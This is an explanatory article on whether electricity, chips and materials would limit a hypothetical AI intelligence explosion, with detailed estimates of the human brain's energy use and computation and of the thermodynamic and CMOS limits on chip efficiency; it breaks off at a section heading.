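# Energy and material limits on an intelligence explosion, and how computers compare with the human brain

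## What an intelligence explosion is and which physical inputs it would use

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. Each better system speeds up the next improvement, so progress becomes rapid and keeps accelerating. The idea dates from the 1960s. Machines that do research still need chips, electricity, metals and buildings, and critics have argued that these needs would slow or prevent the process. They often compare the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, with a large data centre (a building full of computers), which can draw a gigawatt, fifty million times as much.

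### Good's argument and the word "singularity"

The statistician I. J. Good made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is one kind of intellectual work, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

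Good's argument is about designing machines and has no step about building them. When he did discuss building, he treated it as a matter of cost. He estimated that, at $10 per artificial neuron, a simulation of a whole human brain might cost $100 billion. He also noted that components cooled to very low temperatures use little power, which would be valuable in such a machine. In 1962, a critic said on British television that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human intelligence would be poor value, but he guessed that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

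Good's argument depends heavily on that guess, but he gave little support for it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the central open question as how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. If each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, the gains shrink quickly and the process dies out, however much electricity is available. An intelligence explosion could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to physical inputs. The physical question is whether shortages would stop or slow an explosion that could otherwise happen.

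The word "singularity" is older than Good's paper. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, tied the word to machines more intelligent than people and described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded". Vinge expected it between 2005 and 2030, largely because computer hardware was steadily improving. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) counted nine meanings in use. Most fall into three groups: accelerating technological change in general, a point beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Few people, if any, defend the literal mathematical meaning,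 in which progress becomes infinite in a finite time.

Here, "technological singularity" means a hypothetical period of technological change too fast for people to predict or control, in the form of an intelligence explosion. The term does not include a general economic boom. Yudkowsky gives the example of a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run copies of human minds and the world economy doubles every few months, but nothing is more intelligent than a person.

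### Three feedback loops

The physical inputs to an intelligence explosion would depend on how AI improved AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they describe as a rough research note.

In the software loop, AI develops better training methods, better training data and better ways of using a finished model. The physical inputs are existing chips and the electricity to run them. Experiments use computing time, but nobody has to mine or build anything new.

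In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work now done by companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the manufacturing machines). A better chip design has no effect until a factory makes the chips, so this loop needs wafers, factory time and often new tools. It does not necessarily need more factories or power stations, because the new chips can replace old ones and do more computation with the same electricity.

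In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips. This requires all the physical inputs, from ore and refined materials to factories, data centres, power lines and power stations.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explosion by which loops they need. Software alone might be enough to keep progress accelerating. If it isn't, software and chip technology together might be, and if they aren't either, the explosion would need all three loops. Arguments about limited supplies of copper or gas turbines are therefore strongest against the third kind and weakest against the first.

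### Units of energy and computation

A watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second. A watt-hour is an amount of energy, 3,600 joules. A 2,000-watt kettle that boils in three minutes uses 100 watt-hours, as much as a 10-watt light bulb uses in ten hours.

The same difference between power and energy matters for data centres, because cables and power stations limit how much power a site can draw, while its electricity bill depends mostly on how much energy it uses. Power capacity, measured in megawatts or gigawatts, is the most electricity a site can draw at once. Annual energy use is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), and a site that drew one gigawatt all year would use 8.76 TWh. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, put the consumption of all the world's data centres at 485 TWh in 2025, which equals a steady draw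 of about 55 gigawatts.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying 3.7 by 2.4. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and its energy efficiency in FLOP per joule. A joule is about the energy needed to lift an apple one metre. Davidson and colleagues use a figure of about 10^13 (ten trillion) FLOP per joule for chips in 2025. A person doing one operation per second would need more than 300,000 years to do that many.

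An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A walker goes at about 5 kilometres an hour and a propeller plane at about 500, so the plane is two orders of magnitude faster, or 100 times as fast. Writers on this subject count in orders of magnitude because they can be added when several improvements multiply together.

The three loops fit together in one formula:

effective compute per second = software efficiency × FLOP per joule × watts

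Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better software, so a new method that halves the operations needed for a result counts as doubling the compute. It is the product of software efficiency, the operations chips perform per joule, and the power they draw. Better software raises the first factor, better chip designs raise the second, and more chips raise the third because they draw more power. A gigawatt used entirely by chips at 10^13 FLOP per joule would give 10^22 FLOP per second. To get ten times as much effective compute, a company could make its software ten times as efficient, which takes no ore, or find another nine gigawatts and the chips to use them.

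MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the raw computation used in notable AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better methods have cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these raise effective compute for training, which counts both gains, more than tenfold a year. Between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-4, released about four years apart, effective compute rose by a factor of 100,000 to 1 million.

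### From ore to power station

The watts in the formula represent a long supply chain that begins with mining. The environmental group Globaia's map of the AI supply chain lists quartz, copper, iron ore, tin, germanium and rare earths among the raw materials. Refineries turn quartz into polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon, and separate plants supply neon and other industrial gases, as well as the light-sensitive coatings needed to make chips. Manufacturers then grow the silicon into crystals and slice them into thin discs called wafers.

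A chip factory builds circuits on the wafer by laying down layers of material, printing patterns on them and etching parts away. This is the most capital-intensive step in making a chip, according to the OECD's *The chip landscape*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that one wafer of the most advanced kind costs around $20,000 and yields dozens of AI chips.

Those chips still need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory placed beside the chip to feed it data quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the chip and the memory on a single base. Each stage has its own factories, and a shortage can occur at any one of them. Epoch AI assumes that a factory completes the wafer about ten weeks before the finished product is sold, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. These steps therefore add months on an existing production line, and building a new factory takes far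 longer.

Packaged chips go into servers, which go into racks. A rack in an advanced data centre is about the size of a large refrigerator, and the IEA reports that its peak power demand could match that of 65 households by 2027. The building that houses the racks also needs wiring, network equipment and a way to remove heat. A grid connection supplies electricity through high-voltage lines and transformers, which change the voltage. The electricity comes from power stations, which use turbines, reactors or solar panels.

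Refineries and chip factories also use a lot of electricity, so Globaia places energy and water near the bottom of its map, just above the mines. A power shortage may therefore reduce a region's ability to make chips as well as to run them.

### Ceilings, prices and delays

Someone who says that energy or materials will "constrain" an intelligence explosion may mean that they will set an absolute limit on it, raise its cost, or delay it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

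An absolute ceiling is a limit that neither money nor time can move. One example is the least heat that a computer must release when it erases a bit of information, and another is the total output of the sun. Sandberg gives a simple equation for growth under a ceiling, with knowledge as his example:

rate of growth of X = r × (K − X) × X

Here X is the quantity that grows, K is its ceiling and r sets the speed of growth. Growth is nearly exponential while X is far below K, and slows toward zero as X approaches K. The ceiling therefore slows growth a great deal if present AI is near it, but hardly at all for now if it is many orders of magnitude higher.

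A rising price is a softer limit. When copper or electricity becomes scarce, buyers can pay more, use less or switch to something else, depending on what the computing is worth to them. The limit can loosen as buyers become willing to spend more. Good doubted that anyone would put up even a small part of his hundred billion dollars, roughly a trillion in today's prices. But capital spending by five technology companies, most of it on data centres, passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to grow by another 75 per cent in 2026, which would bring the two-year total to about $1.1 trillion.

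In slides on the IEA's report, the agency's Natalie Kauf (2026) lists six bottlenecks for data centres on a scale of years: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the report, gives the delay between order and delivery as about five years for gas turbines, two to three for transformers and one to two for high-end memory. Paying more can get one buyer supplied sooner, but it doesn't quickly shorten the wait for everybody.

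The same input can act as all three kinds of constraint over different periods. For electricity, the constraint is mostly delay over the next few years, perhaps price in the decades after that, and the amount of sunlight available to collect in the very long run. Authors do not always say which kind they mean. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the largest training runs can grow about another 10,000-fold before they meet "power and other limits", probably within a decade. No law of physics sets that figure, and they go on to discuss what would happen if the barrier were overcome.

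To illustrate the effect of a delay, suppose AI systems need one year of research to make themselves ten times better at research, half a year for the next tenfold gain, a quarter of a year for the one after, and so on. Suppose also that there is a three-year wait for new chips and power.

| Wait for new hardware | Time for four tenfold gains |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 years |
| Three years, once | 4.9 years |
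| Three years at first, a third shorter each round | 9.1 years |
| Three years in every round | 13.9 years |

All four cases reach the same 10,000-fold gain, but people have from two to fourteen years to react, depending on the wait. The last case is the only one in which progress stops accelerating and settles into a steady pace, because no round can take less than three years. In the third case, the machines also learn to build faster, so the waits never total more than nine years however many rounds follow, and progress keeps accelerating.

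Yudkowsky describes a real process with the same structure, though he warns that he does not mean it as an argument by analogy. In December 1942, physicists in Chicago started the first man-made, self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron produced 1.0006 new ones on average, so the reaction grew. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of short-lived fission products, and without them the average would have been 0.9946, too low for growth. Because growth depended on these late neutrons, the reaction doubled only every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases almost immediately, had reached 1.0006 by themselves, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

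New hardware would be the slow part of the feedback in an intelligence explosion, as late neutrons are in a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories. The wait for gas turbines would do little to slow the early stages if better software were enough to keep the process going, but would otherwise determine its speed.

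## How much energy the human brain uses and how much it computes

The human brain uses about 20 watts. How much computing it does with that power is far less certain. Plausible estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, and the brain could be more or less efficient than a present-day chip depending on which is right.

### Where the 20 watts comes from

Physiologists can calculate the brain's power use by measuring how much blood flows through it and comparing the oxygen in the blood going in and coming out. An adult brain uses roughly 50 millilitres of oxygen a minute. Each millilitre releases about 20 joules, so the brain uses about 1,000 joules a minute, or 17 watts.

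A quicker way to estimate the brain's power is to start from its share of the body's energy use. The brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy, as the neuroscientist Marcus Raichle notes in *The restless brain*. A small adult uses 1,300 kilocalories a day at complete rest, and a fifth of that is 12.6 watts. A fifth of 2,000 kilocalories, a common figure for a day's food, is 19.4 watts. The second estimate is probably a little high, because Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* gives the 20 per cent as a share of the energy people use at rest.

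Power use also varies with brain size. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) cites a rate of 11.2 watts per kilogram and brain weights from 1,017 to 2,021 grams, which give a range of about 11 to 23 watts. A typical brain of 1.4 kilograms would use about 16 watts. Hard thinking makes little difference, as Raichle reports that a task often adds less than 5 per cent to the brain's baseline energy use.

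### What the brain spends its energy on

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its electrical signals. Pumps in a neuron's outer membrane push sodium out and draw potassium in, which keeps a steady voltage, called the resting potential, across the membrane. If incoming signals shift this voltage far enough, channels in the membrane open, sodium rushes in, and a brief pulse called a spike runs down a long fibre called the axon. At the axon's synapses, or junctions with other neurons, the spike releases chemicals that open channels in the next neuron and let current flow into it.

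Afterwards the pumps have to move the ions (charged atoms) back across the membrane. According to *The Energy Homeostasis Principle*, this takes most of the energy a neuron uses for signalling. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells. An estimate of how many ions cross the membrane therefore gives an estimate of the energy used.

Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated how much energy different processes use in the grey matter of the rat cortex, the brain's outer layer, assuming that each neuron fires four times a second. They found that spikes used the most. But they based the energy per spike on the squid's giant axon, which wastes more sodium than a mammal's axon does, as the review *Synapses* explains. In later measurements, only 25 per cent more sodium entered during a spike than the theoretical minimum, according to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*.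 Revised estimates halve the share of energy used by spikes and attribute the largest share to currents in the receiving neuron.

| Use of signalling energy | 2001 budget | Revised budget |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 22% |
| Currents in the receiving neuron | 34% | about 50% |
| Resting potentials | 13% | 20% |
| Recycling of chemical signals, and other costs | 6% | about 8% |

Besides signalling, the brain uses energy for upkeep, such as making proteins and fats. Carlsmith cites rough estimates that processes other than signalling use 25 per cent of the energy in the cortex's grey matter and 40 per cent in the brain as a whole.

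The total has been measured, but the split comes from a model, parts of which look doubtful. Glial cells, which support the neurons, get no more than 4 per cent in these budgets, but *Astrocytic and neuronal accumulation of elevated extracellular K+* cites magnetic resonance studies that put their share of the cortex's oxygen-based energy use at 20 to 25 per cent. The model's rate of four spikes a second is also too high for a person. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, and that a rate of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

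### Communication and computation

The brain's energy budget can also be divided by purpose. Scientific American puts communication at four-fifths of the energy used in the human cortex. Levy and Calvert (2021) drew the line differently in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. They counted spikes and the release of chemicals at synapses as communication, and only the combining of a neuron's inputs as computation. They attributed 3.5 watts to long-distance communication and 0.1 watts to computation. Both figures are for ATP used in the cortex, so they are far below the 20 watts of glucose that the whole brain takes in.

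Dividing the brain's computation by 0.1 watts instead of 20 would make the brain look 200 times as efficient, but comparing that result with a chip's would be fair only if the chip's figure also excluded the energy used to move data. Moving data accounts for much of a chip's energy use. Fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them, according to a review cited in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*.

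### Three ways to estimate the brain's computation

In his report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith asked how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts.

The usual way to estimate how much the brain computes is to count events at synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith assumes, based mainly on the energy limits on firing, that each receives a spike 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 events a second. In the simplest model each event takes one FLOP, because a spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by a certain amount, and a computer can represent that as one addition. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per event to cover learning and the way the effect of a spike builds and fades, so the estimate ranges from 10^13 to 10^17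 FLOP per second.

The computer must also calculate when each neuron fires. A simple model of a neuron needs 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP per second for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the ion currents, needs about 10^17 FLOP per second for the whole brain, but Carlsmith thinks it is more detailed than necessary.

This method could give far too low an estimate. A computer that updated every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP per second even at one FLOP per update. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and their network used about 10^10 FLOP per second. At that rate per neuron, the whole brain would need about 10^21 FLOP per second, though a smaller network might have been enough.

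The estimate could also be far too high. Carlsmith tries the method on Nvidia's V100, a chip whose speed is known. The V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. At one FLOP per transistor per tick, it would perform 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, but its actual capacity is about 10^14. Counting the chip's parts without knowing how they work together would therefore overestimate its capacity by a factor of about 200,000.

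Another approach is to take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up the computation required to the size of the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that does the first processing of an image. He estimated that detecting an edge or a movement takes 100 calculations, and that the retina does this ten times a second for each of the million fibres in the optic nerve, for a total of 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is 1,000 to a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight or synapses, so it would need 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second. But the retina does more than detect edges and movement. Recent neural networks that predict its output use far more computation, and scaling those up gives 10^16 to 10^20.

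Carlsmith also estimates the brain's computation by scaling up from a program that classifies images about as accurately as people do, which gives 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The estimate depends on his guess at what share of the visual cortex does the same job as the program, and he doubts that this question has an answer.

Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain's 20-watt power supply allows at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. This gives a rough upper bound on the FLOP per second needed to match the brain only if matching it takes no more than one FLOP for each bit it erases. Carlsmith and several of the experts he consulted think this is likely, but it does not follow from physics alone.

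Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 per cent. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. A later essay, *Brain Efficiency*, assumes that each synapse acts about once every two seconds and that each action takes fewer than ten operations. With Carlsmith's count of synapses, that comes to between 5 × 10^13 and 5 × 10^15 operations a second. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on counting synaptic events and would be wrong if that is the wrong thing to count.

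### FLOP per joule

Dividing 10^15 FLOP per second by 20 watts gives 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. The table shows the same calculation for both ends of Carlsmith's main range and compares the results with the 10^13 FLOP per joule that Davidson and colleagues use for chips in 2025.

| Assumed FLOP per second | FLOP per joule at 20 watts | Brain compared with a 2025 chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 20 times less efficient |
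| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 5 times more efficient |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 500 times more efficient |

The answer varies by four orders of magnitude depending on how many operations the brain is assumed to perform. Using 12 watts instead of 20 for the brain's power would change it by only a factor of 1.7, so the exact power hardly matters here. More generally, Sandberg writes in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that assuming a number of operations and then calculating an energy cost "will give you any answer you want".

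### How the brain saves energy

Even at the low end of the range, the brain does a lot of computation on the power of a dim light bulb, partly because it keeps memory and computation in the same place. The strength of a synapse is a stored number, and the synapse applies that number to each signal that arrives. A conventional chip has to fetch its numbers from memory. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a graphics chip would use almost 3,000 joules to read the connection strengths of a brain-sized network once, over a distance of about three centimetres. Doing so 100 times a second would take almost 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only each neuron's signal over such distances, so it has about 10,000 times less data to move.

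The brain also sends few signals. Sandberg calculates that its energy supply allows no more than 1 per cent of its neurons to fire at once. Each spike uses a lot of energy. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives an estimate of about 120 million molecules of ATP per spike in rodents, and Carlsmith cites an estimate of 2.4 billion from Lennie's work on the human cortex. Wiring uses energy too, and *Making BREAD* describes how the brain keeps most of its connections short and packs them in three dimensions.

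The brain's neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while a chip's clock ticks about a billion times. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a copy of the brain's circuits running a thousand times faster would draw 10 kilowatts instead of 10 watts. It would also do a thousand times as many operations per second, so running slowly does not by itself reduce the energy used per operation. But it does let the brain use thin axons, which need less energy per signal. According to Scientific American, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster.

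Neurons work at about 0.07 volts and chips at about 1 volt, so moving the same charge across a neuron's voltage takes about a fourteenth of the energy. The low voltage also makes neurons noisier, because at such low energies heat alone can open or shut their channels. A neuron gets a reliable signal only by combining many channels, and this limits how small it can be. An axon less than about 150 to 200 nanometres across has so few channels that one opening by accident can set off a false spike.

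### Whether FLOP is the right unit

A brain does not do floating-point arithmetic, so measuring its efficiency in FLOP per joule may seem meaningless. Carlsmith points out that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, while a computer does it in a single FLOP. If a person took ten minutes, the brain would use 12,000 joules and achieve less than a ten-thousandth of a FLOP per joule.

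Carlsmith replies that his estimates do not assume that the brain does anything like a FLOP. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. There is no clear answer to how many bricks the steel bridge "equals", but an engineer can still work out a number of bricks that would be enough to do its job. In the same way, 10^15 FLOP per second is a guess at what would be enough for a computer to do the brain's work. A more efficient design might need much less. This is a reasonable way to use the unit when studying an intelligence explosion, because the question is how much hardware the machines would need.

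The objection is harder to answer for memory. Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and can access it fast enough. Ten V100 chips would supply 10^15 FLOP per second on about 3 kilowatts. But if each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses stores about one byte, matching that memory would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 of the same chips, which would draw about 1 to 10 megawatts. Anyone who calls hardware "brain-equivalent" therefore has to say whether they mean equal computation or equal memory, because on these figures matching the memory takes 300 to 3,000 times as many chips.

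## The least energy a computation can take, in chips and in brains

Thermodynamics allows computers about three million times as efficient as the chips of 2025, which performed about 10^13 operations per joule. CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all present chips, will probably stop improving once it is about a hundred times as efficient as it is now.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that a computer must release some heat whenever it erases a bit of information, as Physics World recounts. The derivation is short. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, with equal probability, and the computer resets it to 0. The cell had two possible states before and has one afterwards. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The cell's entropy therefore falls by k ln 2. Total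 entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and they gain it by absorbing heat. Heat Q at temperature T carries entropy Q/T, which gives

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, this is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. *Landauer's Principle* (2016) calls the result "somewhat disputed", but the estimates below all assume it.

Ordinary arithmetic erases bits. A computer that adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7 has lost the inputs, because 2 and 5 would have given the same answer. Davidson and colleagues count these erasures to convert Landauer's limit into operations per joule. At the limit, a joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one loses 8 bits, and they allow 2 more for intermediate steps. Ten erasures per operation gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, three million times the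 2025 figure.

This ceiling applies to any room-temperature computer that erases information, whatever its parts are made of. But ten erasures is a rough estimate, and a real multiplier circuit that erased a bit at every switch would erase far more.

### Why real switches use far more

A switch that used only kT ln 2 of energy would be useless because, as *Brain Efficiency* points out, it would either be wrong half the time or take forever. A transistor holds its state behind an energy barrier, and random thermal motion sometimes pushes an electron over it. The chance of this is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier.

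The chance of heat causing an error has to be tiny, because a chip has so many opportunities for one. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). If every transistor had one chance to fail at each tick, the errors would be as follows.

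| Barrier | Energy in joules | Chance of failure | Errors on the whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| kT ln 2 | 3 × 10^-21 | 1 in 2 | 7 × 10^19 a second |
| 20 kT | 8 × 10^-20 | 2 × 10^-9 | 300 billion a second |
| 40 kT | 1.7 × 10^-19 | 4 × 10^-18 | about 600 a second |
| 60 kT | 2.5 × 10^-19 | 9 × 10^-27 | one every nine days |

Reliability therefore raises the energy needed by a factor of nearly 100. That increase is small for the reliability gained, because each small addition to the energy barrier greatly reduces errors. Most of the gap between real chips and Landauer's limit has other causes.

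Conventional chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit, partly because they switch quickly. A chip changes a signal by connecting a wire abruptly to the power supply, and later to ground. The charge drops through the full voltage and all its energy turns to heat. The signal also has to charge the wire and the inputs of the transistors at the far end. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) cites an industry roadmap that projects the typical energy of a logic signal will level off around 2030 at 0.2 femtojoules (2 × 10^-16 joules), which is 70,000 times Landauer's limit.

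A single operation needs many signals. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit floating-point operation takes about 150 femtojoules. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules, and fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5,000. These transfers are practical only because chips use each number many times after fetching it.

### The ceiling for CMOS

Ho and colleagues asked how efficient a CMOS chip could become if designers optimised it only for efficiency. They assumed that chips stay digital, represent information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, and lose the energy of each signal as heat. They considered three sources of energy loss: switching transistors, charging wires, and current leaking through transistors that are switched off.

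The energy an operation uses for switching is the energy of one switch multiplied by the number of switches. Earlier studies put the least energy per switch between 3 × 10^-20 and 6 × 10^-19 joules, and this estimate uses a slightly wider range. The number of switches is based on a published circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers with about 300 transistors. Typically only a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at each tick, so the lowest count is 30. The highest count is larger because real chips also need control circuits. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it does per tick. Even if only a third of them are used for these operations, that is roughly ten times what a multiplier alone needs, so the highest count is ten times 300, or 3,000.

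The energy lost in wires follows from the physics of a capacitor:

energy per operation = capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage²

The capacitance per metre has hardly changed since 2007, because it depends on the wires' shape and the insulation between them but very little on their size. Ho and colleagues optimistically allowed for a tenfold improvement. They expected the wire per transistor to shrink as transistors do, from about 240 nanometres today to between 12.5 and 190, and assumed at least one wire per switch.

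Voltage matters most because energy use rises with its square. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor still works at 0.036 volts, but it then carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy saving. One estimate uses 0.1 volts as the lowest practical value.

| Quantity | Most efficient case | Least efficient case |
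|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 F | 2 × 10^-10 F |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

Forecasters in the early 2000s expected leakage to overtake every other loss. With the flat transistors of that period, a chip with as many transistors as the H100 would leak about 520 watts. Manufacturers then adopted transistors with a raised fin. The same chip built with these would leak about a hundredth of a watt, so Ho and colleagues left leakage out of the final sum.

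At the logarithmic midpoint of every range, switching and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation, so improving transistors alone would soon stop helping. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations of values from the ranges and got an average ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way.

The 4-bit ceiling can't be compared directly with the H100's 16-bit performance, because the energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. For 16-bit operations the ceiling is 2.9 × 10^14 per joule. The H100 does 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. Using the 4-bit ceiling would wrongly put that improvement at more than 3,000-fold. For 8-bit operations the ceiling is about 1.2 × 10^15 per joule, which is 25,000 times lower than the one Davidson and colleagues derive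 from Landauer's limit.

In their summary of the work, Ho and colleagues say that chips' energy efficiency could still improve by 50 to 1,000 times. They calculate that a chip at the limit, running for a year on as much energy as the world used in 2021, could do about 10^35 16-bit operations, or some ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4.

Frank and Edwards, who work on reversible computing, are more pessimistic. They see a factor of two left on the industry roadmap and perhaps another factor of four before thermal noise interferes. But these figures cover only the energy of a single logic signal, and much of the past progress came from using fewer signals for each useful operation. In their comparison of two supercomputers, Frontier (2022) does about 41,600 times as much computation per joule as ASCI Red (1997). They attribute a factor of 200 to better transistors and 208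 to better design. A tenfold gain from transistors and a twentyfold gain from design would together give the 200-fold gain that Ho and colleagues expect.

### How fast chips are using up the room

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has risen by about 40 per cent a year, doubling every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). For computers in general, Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, which lengthened to 2.7 years after that.

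Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a page with entries as recent as September 2026, still uses the 40 per cent figure and adds that the demand for computing is growing faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, but cheaper computing doesn't necessarily use less energy.

The most efficient chip on Epoch AI's 2024 list, Meta's MTIA, did 2.1 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, one and a half times as many as the H100. The estimated ceiling is 200 times the H100's efficiency. If the trend has continued since 2023, the best chips at the end of 2026 are about 2.7 times as efficient as the H100 and could still improve by a factor of about 75. At the same pace, chips would reach the ceiling around 2039, or between 2035 and 2044 if the ceiling is between 50 and 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

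AI systems that did chip research could reach the energy efficiency limit of CMOS sooner, but they could not exceed it. The chip technology loop could therefore improve the efficiency of CMOS chips by at most about two orders of magnitude.

### Cannell's argument that the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that this leaves little room for an intelligence explosion. He takes human-level AI to mean AI that matches the brain. If the brain were a million times less efficient than physics allows, hardware could still improve a millionfold after machines matched it. That might take two decades at the usual pace and much less in an explosion. But if the brain is already near the limit, engineers will have made most of the possible improvement by the time they match it, and further progress will be slower.

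Cannell estimates the least energy the brain's wiring could use, to show that the brain is near the limit. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about one nanometre long, each of which uses a Landauer-like energy of 0.1 to 1 electronvolt to pass a bit to the next (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). This comes to 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which matches real chips. For all the axons and dendrites in the brain, the same calculation gives 0.1 to 1 watt, within about a factor of ten of estimates of what the brain's signalling uses.

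He then estimates the energy a synapse needs, assuming it multiplies a signal by a stored strength with about 8 bits of precision. An analogue device that represents numbers as counts of particles needs about 100,000 particles to keep random variation small enough for that precision. For all the brain's synapses, this again comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.

Cannell concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a device of its size. He allows that a smaller device with shorter wires could improve on this by a few more orders of magnitude, but argues that removing the heat would be an obstacle. A brain with a tenth of the radius and the same power would have to shed its heat through a hundredth of the surface. This is less of an obstacle for machines, because cold liquid can be pumped through them.

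Frank and Edwards found a similar coincidence with a simpler calculation. They divide the brain's 20 watts by about 700 trillion synaptic events a second and get 29 femtojoules per event, which is close to their estimate of the practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic in CMOS. It is also about ten million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit.

The ceiling from Ho and colleagues can be used to test Cannell's conclusion without relying on Cannell's model of the brain. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, it does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, and CMOS chips at their 8-bit ceiling would be about 24 times as efficient. If the brain does 10^13 FLOP per second, the chips would be 2,400 times as efficient, and if it does 10^17, they would never match its efficiency. Cannell's conclusion is about right for 10^15, but the other two figures are also within Carlsmith's main range.

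### The dispute over wires

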